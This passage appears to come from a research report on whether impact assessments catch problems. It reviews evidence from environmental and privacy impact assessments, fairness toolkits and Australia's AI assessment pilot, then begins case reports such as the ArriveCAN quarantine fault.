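Berman and colleagues see value in usability studies, since a form that nobody understands will not help anyone. They also acknowledge that effectiveness is hard to study, because people disagree about how to measure outcomes such as fairness and because a company's incentives can stop a good tool from having any effect. They suggest learning from education, where the US government runs a clearinghouse that reviews the evidence on whether teaching methods work. Their own review covers only public documents, so it may have missed better evaluations that companies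 have not published.

Effectiveness in this sense is broader than detection, so detection needs to be tested separately. A form that led a company to collect better data would rightly count as effective even if it revealed no faults in the company's current model.

### Measuring detection with planted faults

The simplest way to test detection is for researchers to hide faults in working models and give those models to teams. One model might reject far more qualified applicants from one region than from others, and another might fail on scanned documents. Some models should have no planted fault, because otherwise a form that makes people suspicious of everything would appear to work very well.

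The researchers would randomly assign each team to complete a principle-based form, complete a form that requires error rates for each group of people, or examine the model for the same amount of time without a form. The third condition is essential because teams may find a model's faults just by spending time examining it, whichever form they use.

The main result would be the share of planted faults that each group found. The researchers should also record how many teams with a faulty model gave satisfactory answers, which would directly measure false reassurance.

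If teams without a form found the fault 10% of the time and teams with one found it 30% of the time, such a trial would need about 60 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With three groups, that is about 180 teams, compared with at most 12 in the classroom. The teams would also need a reason to want their model approved, such as a bonus for launching on time, because people with nothing to lose may answer more honestly than a real product team.

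## Surveys on how often environmental assessments change decisions

Since the early 1990s, researchers have asked people involved in building projects whether an environmental impact assessment (EIA) changed the project's design or the consent decision, in which a public authority approves or refuses the project. Either change would count as substantive effectiveness, but would not necessarily show that the EIA detected a problem.

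### The early studies

Cashmore and colleagues collected the results of twelve studies in their 2004 review, and the table shows seven of them. The 1997 British study is *The Effect of Environmental Assessment on UK Local Planning Authority Decisions* (Wood and Jones, 1997), and the international survey is *Environmental Assessment in a Changing World* (Sadler, 1996).

| Country and year | Sample | Effect on consent | Effect on design |
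|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1993 | 22 environmental statements, 19 questionnaires | 55% "important", none "very important" | 47% minor changes, 11% major changes |
| Netherlands, 1994 | 10 EIAs | 20% to 60% effective, depending on the evidence used | 50% influenced |
| International, 1996 | 324 questionnaires | 23% "very influential", 46% "moderately influential" | 14% "very influential", 42% "moderately influential" |
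| UK, Germany and Spain, 1996 | 18 environmental statements | Not assessed | 95% modified |
| Netherlands, 1997 | 100 projects, over 600 telephone interviews | 79% clear impact on opinions, design or both | 52% changed |
| UK, 1997 | 40 consent decisions | 35% "substantial" or "considerable", 26% "some" or "moderate" | 68% modified |
| England and Wales, 2002 | 58 planning officers | 28% "large", 46% "medium" | Not assessed |

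Most respondents thought the EIA influenced consent, but usually only moderately. In each study that counted design changes, at least half of the projects changed. The samples are mostly small and European, and the categories are loosely defined. In the 1993 British study, 11% of projects had major changes, whereas the researchers in the three-country study classed 75% of the British modifications as major. That study covered only six British statements, so its projects may have been unusual, and the two teams may also have understood "major" differently.

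### Forty British decisions

Wood and Jones read the files on 40 planning decisions and interviewed planning officers, developers and consultants. In the UK, a planning officer typically studies an application and recommends approval or refusal, and elected councillors decide on large projects.

Developers modified about two thirds of the projects. They changed 31% of all projects only before publishing the environmental statement (the report of the environmental impact assessment, or EIA), 16% only afterwards, and 21% at both stages. Of the planning officers, 35% said the EIA had a substantial or considerable influence on their recommendation.

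Yet only one officer (3%) thought the decision would have been the opposite without the EIA. Another 47% thought the EIA had made no difference to the decision. The remaining 50% thought the decision would have been the same but saw other benefits, such as extra information or help in writing the consent conditions. These percentages are consistent with 38 answers, split 1, 18 and 19. With so few answers, the true reversal rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

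The answers about influence and reversal can both be true. Suppose a council is almost certain to approve a quarry because the region needs stone. The EIA shows that lorries would wake people in a nearby village, so the officer recommends banning them before 7 a.m. The officer could honestly say that the EIA had a considerable influence and that the council would have approved the quarry without it.

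The officers may also have exaggerated the EIA's influence. According to Cashmore and colleagues, Wood and Jones found that even when officers credited the EIA with more than marginal influence, the summary reports for decision-makers did not reflect that influence. A document written at the time is usually better evidence than a later interview, although an officer might have used the EIA without mentioning it in the report.

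*Environmental assessment in the UK planning process*, by Jones, Wood and Dipper, also presents data on 40 case studies. It describes the performance of environmental assessment as mixed, but reports an "overwhelming" response that it had been of benefit. People can easily agree that an assessment was of benefit, since making an officer slightly better informed would count.

### A Dutch study and an international survey

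The Dutch study, by ten Heuvelhof and Nauta, found that an EIA had a clear impact on 79 of 100 projects. An impact could be a change to the design (52% of projects) or to the opinions of people involved in the decision (68%). In 27% of the projects, therefore, the EIA changed opinions but not the design.

The scoring was fairly strict. Sadler explains that the researchers counted an influence only if the developer and the public authority both agreed that it had occurred and most of the other parties supported them. Still, all the evidence came from participants, most of whom were civil servants or technical experts.

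The answers were less favourable when the Dutch researchers asked whether the benefits had justified the time and money. An assessment can evidently have a clear impact without being worth much to the people who carry it out. The net benefit was rated large for 14% of the EIAs, reasonable for 26%, small for 30% and absent for 30%.

Sadler's survey had 324 respondents, and 170 of them belonged to the International Association for Impact Assessment, a professional body. Only about 15% of the association's members replied, perhaps because the questionnaire took more than 40 minutes. Most respondents' experience came from North America, Western Europe and Australia.

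Cashmore and colleagues list Sadler's 23% and 46% under the effect on consent, but the question was how much EIAs influence decision-makers to take environmental considerations fully into account. A council could give the environment full consideration and still approve every project, so the figures are only loosely comparable with those of Wood and Jones.

Respondents were less positive about more demanding goals. Seventy per cent thought EIAs always or often lead to better-informed decisions, and 54% thought they always or often prevent damage. Only 33% thought EIAs always or often reduce impacts as far as practicable, and 18% thought they avoid irreversible changes.

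### Influence, modification, reversal and outcome

The rates differ partly because the researchers asked about different things. Influence is the easiest to achieve, since a decision-maker only has to give the EIA some weight. Modification requires a change to the project, which can be as small as moving a fence or as large as moving a motorway. Reversal requires that the authority make the opposite decision. An environmental outcome is a change in the river, forest or air, which a survey of planners cannot measure.

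The share of EIAs judged effective depends on the evidence used, even for the same set of projects. In 1994, two Dutch ministries reviewed ten EIAs in three ways. They judged 20% effective when they used project documents and similar sources, 40% when they also reconstructed how each decision came about, and 60% when they relied on the participants' own interpretations. The documents may have left out real influence, or the participants may have given the EIAs too much credit.

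Reversals are probably rare because an EIA usually comes after the developer has bought the land or a minister has promised the road. Ortolano and Shepard (1995) discuss the criticism that the standard model of EIA, in which someone compares the alternatives and chooses the best one, ignores politics and treats decision-making unrealistically. Cashmore and colleagues found that EIAs mostly lead to fine-tuning of a project rather than serious consideration of a different one.

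In some countries, the law also limits what an EIA can achieve. Emerson notes that US federal courts have restricted the substantive effect of the National Environmental Policy Act. A federal agency has to follow the Act's procedure but does not have to choose the least harmful option.

A modification may not improve the environment either. Tinker et al. (2005) point out that people often treat the measures promised in an environmental statement as non-binding proposals. Suppose a developer adds a row of trees to the plans to shield a village from dust. The trees would count as a modification in a survey, but they would help the village only if the developer planted them and kept them alive. An authority can make the promise a condition of consent, but someone then has to check that the developer keeps it. Only 38% of Sadler's respondents thought EIAs had much or moderate influence on whether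 there were arrangements to monitor a project's effects.

People also disagree about which of these results an EIA should achieve. Hochstetler (2017), in *Environmental impact assessment*, studied Brazil, where businesses criticised the process as costly and slow, while environmental activists said it failed to protect the environment. Neither group gave much credit to the procedural improvements that licensing professionals had made. A survey there could produce a high or a low success rate depending on whom the researchers asked.

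None of these measures shows whether assessments detect problems. The closest is the British officers' report that the EIA provided additional information, but that information may have been new only to the officers.

### Self-reported influence and the missing comparison

Nearly everyone surveyed had a stake in the answer. Consultants earn money by writing EIAs, and planning officers may not want to admit that they ignored one. Developers might play down an EIA if they resented paying for it, or praise it if they wanted credit for a greener project. Cashmore and colleagues cite the researcher Lars Emmelin's point that an emerging profession can be expected to speak favourably of its own work.

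Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. In a 1996 study by the UK's Department of the Environment, 80% of the 15 planning officers thought EIAs had much or some influence on consent decisions. Only 37% of the 22 consultees, the organisations that comment on an application, thought so, while 36% did not know. The officers were closer to the decisions and may have known more, but they also had more reason to defend those decisions.

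Self-interest doesn't always make the answers more favourable. Sadler thought the specialists in the international survey tended to be self-critical, and they did give EIAs low marks for monitoring and for avoiding irreversible damage. Their answers are probably more useful for comparing the strengths and weaknesses of EIAs than for estimating how often EIAs work.

A bigger problem is that the early surveys had no comparison group. Developers often change a project after talking to planners, neighbours or their own engineers, whether or not the law requires an EIA. For example, if 68% of projects with an EIA changed, but 55% of similar projects would have changed without one, the EIA would account for only 13 of the 68 percentage points in the survey result. In a summary of British research, Sadler acknowledges that some of the modifications might have happened anyway.

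Wood and Jones came closer to a comparison by asking officers what would have happened without the EIA. This is a better question than whether the EIA had influence, but officers have to imagine the answer, and some effects of EIAs are hard to exclude. For example, an officer who has worked with EIAs for years may have learned to ask about groundwater even when there is no EIA.

Such slow changes are plausible. Sadler reports that in 71% of the Dutch cases, the parties expected the environmental information to influence what they did in the future. Cashmore and colleagues also describe the extensive expertise that developed around EIAs in the UK, including 280 specialist consultancies. They argue that EIAs may have had more effect by changing institutions and attitudes than by changing individual decisions, but accept that this would be extremely hard to prove.

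### Whether EIAs deter bad projects

Supporters of EIAs can reply that surveys of applications miss the worst projects, because a company that expects an EIA to reveal serious damage may choose another site or drop the plan before it applies. Cashmore and colleagues accept that there is evidence of this deterrence but think its size would be extremely difficult to measure. Sadler reports a widespread belief that EIAs lead developers to abandon unsound proposals early, but says researchers have found this difficult to document.

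The effect of EIAs could be much larger than the number of reversed decisions suggests. Suppose a council receives 100 applications and reverses its decision on three of them because of the EIAs. If the prospect of an EIA had already led developers to abandon ten other projects, EIAs would have stopped 13 of 110 projects, or about 12%, but a survey of the applications would show only 3%.

A low reversal rate fits two opposite explanations equally well. Developers may propose only sound projects because they fear the EIA, or the EIA may be too weak to stop unsound ones. In Sadler's survey of governments, six countries estimated that developers withdrew between 1% and 20% of projects before approval, but these were rough guesses about projects that had already entered the process. None of the countries that handled more than 1,000 assessments a year could estimate how those assessments had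 affected decisions.

An EIA may also deter the wrong projects, since a small company might give up a fairly clean project because it cannot afford the EIA, while a large company goes ahead with a dirty one. In a 1993 audit that Sadler summarises, the ANAO, Australia's national auditor, warned that fear of unnecessary costs and delays could discourage investment in major projects, and that developers had an incentive to manipulate or avoid the process.

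Researchers could separate deterrence from avoidance by studying projects near the size at which an EIA becomes compulsory. The requirement is working as its supporters hope if developers respond by choosing less harmful sites, but the environment may gain very little if they only shrink their applications to just below the threshold.

### When the changes happen

Changes made before an application are the closest thing to deterrence that researchers can observe directly. In Denmark, researchers found that developers had modified about half of the projects before formally applying. Over 90% of projects changed during the formal process, although most of those changes were minor.

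The British figures are similar. Wood and Jones found that 52% of projects had changed before the developer published the environmental statement. Early changes are useful because moving a building on a drawing is easy. But an interviewer has to rely on the developer's account of why the plans changed. The developer may have moved a building to protect a stream or because the ground was too soft.

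The Danish researchers also found that the range of environmental issues narrowed as the process went on. An assessment that begins with a broad view of the environment may therefore change only what planners already regulate.

In Denmark, the public authority writes the EIA report, rather than the developer. *Theorising EIA effectiveness* (2015) reports a national survey and expert interviews there and compares the results with those from the UK and the Netherlands. Giving the authority this larger role may make EIAs more effective, but only when it suits the authority's interests. For example, a municipality that wants the jobs from a new factory may write a report that is no more critical than the factory owner's would be. The study also found that a powerful complaints system increased the public's influence.

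*The effectiveness of EIA as an instrument for environmental governance* (Arts, Runhaar and colleagues, 2016) compared the Netherlands and the UK after about 25 years of environmental impact assessments (EIAs) under European law. A literature review and online surveys of EIA professionals suggested that EIAs were about equally effective in bringing environmental concerns into decisions in both countries. Because the two countries govern EIAs differently, Arts and colleagues wanted to know why perceived effectiveness did not differ more. The differences in governance may matter less than expected, or professionals in each country may judge EIAs by what they are used to, and more surveys of the same kind could not show which explanation is right.

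### A comparison group in India

In 2006, India began requiring mines of between 5 and 25 hectares to hold a public hearing as part of their environmental clearance, as larger mines already had to. Pande and Sudarshan (2019), in *Harnessing transparency initiatives to improve India's environmental clearance process*, compared how the two groups changed after the reform. If the smaller mines improved more than the larger ones, the hearings would be a likely reason.

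Pande and Sudarshan used satellite data to estimate air pollution and vegetation loss at each mine, and readings from monitoring stations to measure water pollution nearby, instead of asking participants about influence. They found no significant effect of the hearings on pollution, deforestation, the cost of the mine or the time officials took to decide.

Mines that applied after the reform were 19 percentage points more likely to clear land illegally before receiving approval. The increase was no greater among mines newly subject to hearings, so the cause was probably something other than the hearings that affected mines of all sizes. Without this comparison, a researcher might have attributed the increase to the hearings.

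The sample was small, the period was short, and some water monitors were far from the mines, so the study could have missed a modest effect of the hearings. The hearings may also have brought benefits that nobody measured, such as local jobs. Because mines in both groups had to prepare an EIA, the study tests the effect of adding a hearing rather than the effect of the EIA itself.

Some hearings also barely consulted the public. In a 2011 case about a coal mine in Chhattisgarh, villagers who opposed the project disrupted the hearing and left, and the magistrate then resumed it with only a few supporters present. India's National Green Tribunal called it "a mockery of public hearing" and overturned the mine's clearance. A well-run hearing might do more than the average one in the study.

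The data also suggest that companies shifted to smaller mines to avoid the costs of the reform. A smaller mine may do less damage, but if companies open several in place of one large one, the total damage could be the same or worse, and regulators would have more sites to inspect.

*Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (2025), an American study of 108 environmental impact statement processes, argues that people's right to comment on and criticise government decisions makes a difference. This is compatible with the Indian result, because whether participation changes a decision is a separate question from whether it reduces pollution.

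### What the rates imply for a shorter form

In the British studies, planners and others involved rated consultation as slightly more influential than the EIA report. Cashmore and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may trust outside groups more than a report that the developer paid for. Many decision-makers also do not read the whole report, because they lack the time or the technical knowledge. An AI form that a team completes and its own managers approve involves no consultation, so it lacks what may have been the more influential part of the EIA process.

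Having a decision-maker outside the organisation also matters. Nearly three quarters of the officers in Wood and Jones's study considered the environmental statement adequate, yet officers asked for more information in 68% of cases and could delay the project until they got it. A manager inside the organisation can also send a form back, but may be under pressure to launch the same system. Canada's AI form is better in this respect than a purely internal one because of its published results and peer reviews.

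Without these outside pressures, the form's effect depends on the changes the team makes while filling it in. About half of the projects in the British and Danish evidence changed early, which is encouraging, but their developers knew that a public authority would later read the assessment and could refuse the project. A team whose form is filed without review has less reason to change anything, so the share of such teams that make changes is probably lower than half.

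Software is easier to change than a half-designed bridge, so an AI form could lead to more modifications than an EIA. If AI forms follow the pattern in environmental assessment, most of the changes would be small, such as adding a warning or an extra human check, and few teams would decide not to use the system.

Suppose an AI form stopped 3% of projects, the share of British decisions that an officer thought the EIA had reversed. In the earlier example, where 300 of 1,000 AI systems have a serious fault, the form would stop 30 systems. Even if all 30 were faulty, the other 270 faulty systems would go ahead unless the form also led teams to fix them. Most of the benefit would have to come from changes to projects, and a reviewer would need to know whether those changes fixed the serious faults.

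Nielsen, Christensen and Kørnøv (2005), in *EIA screening in Denmark*, studied screening, a brief review that determines whether a project needs a full EIA. They concluded that screening itself works as a form of regulation and can bring environmental benefits at a reasonable cost. So a short assessment can be useful. But in screening, a public authority can demand the full EIA, which gives developers a reason to improve a project early.

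Short assessments can also be used to avoid longer ones. According to Sadler, US agencies increasingly avoided a full impact statement by promising enough mitigation to bring a project's expected harm below the threshold for requiring one. Critics objected that in some cases the public could not comment and nobody monitored whether the mitigation worked. In Norway, some authorities helped developers avoid a full EIA by accepting a more detailed initial notice instead. Of 107 projects that gave notice between 1990 and 1994, 49 were approved at that stage, 26 went on to a full EIA, and 32 were still pending.

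Officials under pressure may not apply the short procedure properly either. In *Compensatory mitigation and screening rules in environmental impact assessment*, Macintosh and Waugh examined Australian screening decisions between 2000 and 2013. One type of decision exempts a project from full assessment if the developer carries it out in a particular manner, and almost one in five of these decisions were unlawful. They attribute this to convenience, since the department had many projects to assess, tight deadlines and limited resources. An agency with hundreds of AI tools and a small review team could easily end up in the same position.

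An agency could test whether its own AI form does better by introducing it to teams in stages, in random order, and comparing each system's planned design on the first day with the version the team launches. Teams still waiting for the form would show how much designs change without it.

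## Surveys and interviews on privacy and AI assessments

Researchers have less evidence on whether privacy impact assessments (PIAs) change anything than on whether environmental assessments do. For *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild*, Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues (2024) searched four scientific databases for studies of how organisations use PIAs in practice. They narrowed 746 records to 45 studies. Only four were quantitative, and all four used surveys.

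The strongest of the four surveys went to the data protection authorities of the EU's 27 member states, and 17 replied, mostly with free-text opinions. The other three surveys used unrepresentative samples. Much of the remaining literature is case studies and first-hand accounts, including descriptions of how Nokia, Siemens and Vodafone assess privacy. People who work with a company's process know it well but have a reason to describe it favorably.

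Iwaya and colleagues report contradictory results on whether PIAs are effective, whether they should be compulsory, and whether an assessor can be truly independent. With so few measurements, these are mostly disagreements between experts. Of the 45 studies, 43 mention benefits and 39 mention drawbacks, so at least 37 mention both.

### Assessments for show

Iwaya and colleagues sorted the drawbacks into 17 themes. The third most common was perfunctory assessment, in which people complete a PIA out of duty and with little interest in the result. Some practitioners described completing the document as standard practice, shelving it and later citing it as a metric. Others said the PIA came so late that changing the design would have been expensive. A study of US government agencies described symbolic compliance, in which organisations adopt PIAs to look legitimate while changing as little as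 possible.

Iwaya and colleagues also warn about checklists, because a team may tick off a system's properties without understanding the risks. Their examples are the British and French data protection authorities' methods, which are more thorough than most yes/no AI forms. The warning is an expert judgement rather than a measurement. It comes from a 2016 paper that proposed a different method, and one of its authors also worked on the review. Iwaya and colleagues accept that people can misuse thorough methods too.

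More recently, for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries between February and April 2025. They recruited people through their own networks and by referral, so the counts describe this group and not the profession.

Fourteen of the 26 used methods that they or their organisations had developed, rather than established ones. These methods may suit an organisation better, but outsiders can't tell what a "yes" to having done a privacy impact assessment means. Of the 24 who discussed how detailed assessments were, half used or had seen lightweight versions, and some considered these close to box-ticking.

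Two of the American participants criticised the short threshold assessments that determine whether a project needs a full PIA. A privacy consultant gave the example of a yes/no question on whether a project uses personal data. A team can answer "no" and skip the full assessment even though some of its information legally counts as personal data. The consultant preferred separate questions about specific types of data, such as names and biometric data, because these are harder to overlook. A privacy engineer said that someone who doesn't understand the system may fill in the threshold assessment wrongly and conclude that there are few or no risks.

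### Who checks the answers

Twelve of the 26 professionals had no explicit criteria for deciding whether a finished assessment was good enough. Nine relied on completeness, which shows only that someone filled in the form. The privacy engineer, who had worked on more than 300 assessments, said it was very hard to know how accurate the answers were "without testing", and that many privacy teams lack people with auditing skills. A researcher in Belgium similarly said that templates can ensure that people enter all the required information, but not that the information is correct.

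The people whose data an organisation uses could catch some of the errors, but assessors rarely ask them. Of the 21 participants who discussed involving these people, 11 said they rarely or never did, and five said they did. Reasons for leaving them out included cost, confidentiality and clients who saw no point in it. Several participants also said that assessments focus on risks to the organisation, such as fines, rather than risks to individuals.

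Follow-up was also patchy. Of the eleven participants who discussed checking whether teams had carried out the measures they promised, six followed up, and a seventh had negotiated audit rights so that independent auditors could check. The other four could see little or nothing of what happened next, or had no part in it.

The EU's AI Act may add to the workload by requiring some organisations that use high-risk AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights. Five of the 26 participants had already done such an assessment. One participant warned of "assessment fatigue", and others complained of paperwork and overlapping laws. Tired staff may be more likely to copy old answers, although Wairimu and colleagues did not measure this. But a Swedish data protection specialist welcomed more assessments, saying that people in IT are reluctant to do the right thing without them.

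### Projects that changed or stopped

The interviewers had a prepared question on whether a PIA had led to changes in the system, but Wairimu and colleagues do not report how many participants said it had. A British privacy adviser said they would stop a project if all of it was high-risk, and the head of privacy at a Polish organisation said they block an activity when the risks are too high. Both were describing their policy rather than particular projects, so their statements do not show how often assessors stop anything.

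The more concrete measures were smaller, such as updating a privacy notice, restricting some uses of data, training staff and deleting data from certain systems. A data governance manager in Brazil said a project could go ahead while the team was still working on the measures, with the organisation accepting the remaining risk.

A privacy impact assessment can also reveal a problem to the organisation while falsely reassuring people who read the published version. Iwaya and colleagues cite a practitioner who described clients not welcoming the recommendations and tension over the final report, where the wording could mask the main issues so that critics could not use them.

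Eight participants said that assessments make an organisation's activities more visible, which is the closest the accounts come to describing detection. The American consultant considered this the main benefit, because the managers of a large organisation often don't know what happens inside it. For example, they might learn from a PIA that one department has been sending customer records to a supplier for years. The department already knew, so this would be disclosure rather than detection, but the managers could then stop the transfers.

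### Developers and fairness toolkits

Lawyers and privacy officers often carry out privacy assessments. *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) examined how fairness toolkits affect developers' work by studying 30 people who develop or evaluate machine-learning models. A fairness toolkit is code that calculates fairness metrics, such as the gap between two groups' error rates, and can adjust a model to improve them.

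In a realistic task, each participant had to find out whether a hospital could use a model to predict which patients would need to return within 30 days. Ten participants had no practical experience with fairness methods. After the first task, they received a tutorial on one of two popular toolkits, then did a similar task about predicting the use of medical services.

The toolkits seemed to help these ten people. In the first task they did not naturally think about fairness, but in the second they discussed whether the model's results might be unfair and how to balance fairness against accuracy. However, all ten did the tasks in the same order, and the interviewers had already asked them about possible harms. One participant said the discussion had changed their view more than the toolkit had.

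Many participants also calculated every metric the toolkits offered without considering which ones suited the task, and declared a model satisfactory once it reached values that they had often chosen arbitrarily. Six of the ten beginners did this, as did four of the nine people with some experience of fairness methods and two of the 11 with a lot of experience. The groups are small, but the decline with experience is plausible. The volunteers were unpaid and typically took part to learn about harms or to help research, so developers in general may be less careful.

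Using a toolkit takes more work than filling in a yes/no form, because the developer has to run the model and look at numbers. Twelve of the 30 still treated it as a checkbox exercise. Adding error rates to an AI form would therefore not guarantee that the team thinks about them.

Discussion with other people may matter more than the toolkit. All ten participants who had learned about fairness by working with researchers or interdisciplinary teams chose their metrics to suit the task. Balayn and colleagues saw no sign that the toolkits affected how people thought about wider questions of harm, such as whether the hospital should use a model at all. Participants said that whoever requests a model usually decides whether to deploy it, so a developer who finds a problem may be unable to act on it.

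### The Australian pilot

The pilot of Australia's AI form is the most direct evidence in favour of such forms, because government staff used one in their own agencies and then reported what it had done for them. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* lists 43 assessments reported by the 21 agencies, although a breakdown by agency adds up to 42. In 22 assessments, the team rated every risk as low and stopped after the threshold assessment. Another 14 continued past that stage, and the agencies did not specify the type of the other seven. Only two of the projects had a high-risk rating.

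The Digital Transformation Agency wanted a survey response after each assessment and received 23 responses from 16 agencies. Some responses covered several assessments. The agency's table of yes/no answers is labelled as covering all 23 responses, but the percentages fit a total of 22, not 23. For example, the form was reported to have helped manage new risks in 50% of responses, and half of 23 is not a whole number. The counts below are calculated from the percentages using a total of 22.

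| Survey question | Yes | No | Not applicable or not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the form help to identify risks that existing processes would have missed? | 15 | 7 | 0 |
| Did it help to manage such risks? | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Did the assessment lead to changes in the project? | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| Did an approver want more information before approving? | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Did the team need to consult specialists? | 12 | 6 | 4 |
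| Was existing governance sufficient to oversee this use of AI? | 15 | 4 | 3 |

A separate chart includes all 23 responses to the question about new risks, with 15 "yes" answers, seven "no" answers and one blank. The share that reported new risks is 65% with the blank included and 68% without it. Nine of 22 projects, or 41%, changed.

These results are encouraging for a form that takes so little effort. In nearly 90% of the responses, the reported time to fill it in was five working days or less, and just over half of the assessments involved four people or fewer. The share of projects that changed is only slightly lower than in the European surveys of environmental assessments, which are far longer and more expensive. More than half of the teams consulted a specialist, and in half of the cases an approver wanted to know more, so the form often led to discussion. The Digital Transformation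 Agency's *Findings and recommendations* reports that even large agencies with extensive risk processes said the form had helped them identify risks that those processes had missed.

The respondents do not seem to have praised everything, since none gave the form the top rating for usefulness and half reported no change to the project. But they had some reason to be polite, because the Digital Transformation Agency ran the pilot after co-leading the taskforce that wrote the form. The survey was also not anonymous. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix B* shows that it began with fields for the project's name, the agency, and a contact officer's name and email address.

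### New risks and confirmed faults

A risk is something that might go wrong, whereas a fault is something that is already wrong. Suppose a team plans to use AI to summarise case files and realises, while filling in the form, that a summary could leave out a client's disability. The team has identified a risk. If it then checks 200 summaries and finds that 14 leave out a disability mentioned in the file, it has confirmed a fault. The team would truthfully answer "yes" to the survey question about new risks whether or not it ran the check.

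Most of the teams in the pilot had little opportunity to confirm anything because their projects were in the early exploratory stages. Only a handful of participants reported assessing a system in production. A team without a working system can still foresee problems, as the students in the classroom experiment did with an imaginary chatbot. Such early warnings are easy to act on, but the team can't measure how often its system fails.

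Some of the projects may not have been real. In emails to the tax office that the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) later released, the organisers encouraged agencies without a suitable project to try the full assessment on a hypothetical one. The published results do not show how many did so. The emails also show that agencies had little time for the pilot. The tax office planned two assessments, completed one, and returned its survey about seven weeks after the pilot ended.

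The survey question about new risks also required people to imagine what their existing processes would have missed. This is difficult at an early stage, before the security review, the privacy assessment and most of the testing, because a later check might have caught the same risk. An engineer on the project could also have already known about a risk that the agency's processes had not captured, in which case the form made the risk known to others but did not detect it.

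The answers about governance suggest that some of the new risks the form found were minor. Fifteen of the 22 responses said the form had identified risks that existing processes would have missed, and 15 said existing governance was sufficient, so at least eight said both. These answers are compatible if respondents were thinking of the risk process when answering the first question and the oversight committee when answering the second. But a team that had just discovered a serious gap would probably be less satisfied with its governance.

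At least six of the 15 responses that reported new risks did not report a change to the project. The teams may have judged the risks acceptable or already had suitable safeguards. A "yes" to the question about changes also does not show how much the project changed.

The Digital Transformation Agency wanted to study how people completed the form, not the content of their answers. Agencies had to submit only the surveys, although some also shared their assessments. The pilot was therefore mainly a study of usability, and it was useful for that purpose. In a notice about the next version, the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) promised clearer guidance, better usability and more flexibility. Finding out whether the new risks were real would have required testing the systems.

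### Gaps in the pilot

None of the 14 teams that went beyond the threshold assessment finished the form or got through the legal review, and only a handful went before an internal governance body. Some of the 14 projects were low-risk, and agencies put them through the later sections as an exercise. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about how the complete form works for risky systems, where it matters most.

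Thirteen of the 23 survey responses came from teams that had completed only the threshold assessment. The other ten could account for at most ten of the 15 reports of new risks, so at least five came from teams that had not reached the detailed questions on fairness, testing and transparency. Teams may therefore be finding many of the new risks through the threshold assessment, with its nine risk ratings. That would support the use of short forms, provided that the ratings are right.

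There are reasons to doubt the ratings. In the survey, 43% of responses named the risk assessment as particularly challenging, and participants said the officers who fill in the form "don't know what they don't know". The Digital Transformation Agency suggests this as one possible reason the pilot had few risky projects. Staff who were unfamiliar with AI may have rated the risk of some projects too low, and so never reached the later sections. The survey could not have revealed such false reassurance, because people can report only the risks they noticed. Its results would also count a team as a success if the team found a trivial problem but missed its most serious one.

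The legal review shows how a demanding item can become easier to satisfy. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) released emails with Services Australia, which runs welfare payments, in which staff objected to having a lawyer sign off that "all legal requirements are met". They thought the meaning was unclear and pointed out that whether the statement is true depends mostly on things the project team controls. They proposed asking instead whether the team had obtained legal advice and implemented the recommendations. The objection is reasonable from a lawyer's point of view, but the new wording covers the team's process rather than whether the project is lawful. A team that followed poor advice could truthfully answer yes for an unlawful project.

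The survey also drew only 22 responses, and they were not a random sample. The agencies had volunteered, and five of the 21 returned no survey. Agencies that got little out of the form may have been less inclined to reply. Even if the responses had been a random sample of government AI projects, the true share of projects that change could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 61%. The Digital Transformation Agency itself warns that these limits make it hard to draw strong conclusions.

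The pilot still gives some support to the argument that forms prompt people to act. In the invented example of 1,000 AI systems, 123 of the 300 faulty ones would change if 41% of their teams changed something because of the form, as the pilot's estimate suggests. If every change fixed the serious fault, the share of faulty systems would fall from 30% to about 18%. If only one change in four did, it would fall to about 27%, and if teams only added warning labels and documentation, it might not fall at all. The pilot does not estimate how many changes fix a serious fault.

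## Case reports of faults missed and faults found

Serious faults that nobody noticed while filling in a form sometimes become public later, and anyone can then compare them with the paperwork. The table lists two systems deployed with a serious fault or gap and two whose problems were found in tests.

| System | Paperwork | Problem | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArriveCAN, Canada's border app | Published AIA with a moderate impact rating | Told about 10,200 exempt travellers to quarantine | Complaints from travellers |
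| Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app for US immigration agents | Public inventory entry | Most safeguards unfinished while agents used the app | The entry itself |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant, in Dutch education | DPIA with technical tests | Unclear data collection and wrong personal details in answers | Measurements by outside experts |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam's model for screening welfare applications | Bias tests before and during a pilot | Wrongly flagged some groups more often than others | The city's own measurements |

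### The default value in ArriveCAN

During the pandemic, people entering Canada used ArriveCAN to submit their travel and vaccination details. On 28 June 2022, the Canada Border Services Agency released version 3.0. Over the next three weeks, the app told about 10,200 fully vaccinated travellers with Apple devices to quarantine, although they were exempt, and warned them of fines of up to $5,000. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) explains what went wrong.

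The app recorded whether each traveller was exempt from quarantine in a field called "quarantine_exempted". The field was "false" by default, and the app normally changed it to "true" if the traveller had a valid proof of vaccination or a medical exemption, or was a child with a fully vaccinated adult. If someone with an Apple device selected the travellers for a trip, saved the form and finished it later, the app never did this check, and the field stayed "false". A value of "false" could therefore mean either that the traveller had to quarantine or that the app had not determined their status.

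Border officers could not see the mistake. They reviewed travellers in another program, which calculated quarantine requirements separately and did not display the app's field. That program showed the affected travellers as fully vaccinated and exempt. The field would have changed only if an officer had changed something in the program, and no officer had a reason to. After the travellers went home, the app sent them the quarantine notice. It also sent the wrong value to the Public Health Agency of Canada, whose staff could phone anyone who didn't respond.

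Before releasing this version, the border agency had run over 1,800 test cases and more than 2,700 regression tests, which check whether a new version has broken something that used to work. The team could truthfully have answered "yes" on a form asking whether it had tested the app, and could even have given an impressive answer if asked how many tests it had run.

The agency said the fault affected 0.5% of the submissions it received in those weeks. If its testers had copied 1,800 real submissions at random, including every save and return, they would have hit the fault about nine times on average. The chance of missing it would have been about 1 in 8,000. Testers don't normally choose cases this way, because they also want to try functions that people rarely use. But the calculation suggests the number of tests mattered much less than which steps the testers copied and whether they checked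 the field afterwards.

### What ArriveCAN's assessment covered

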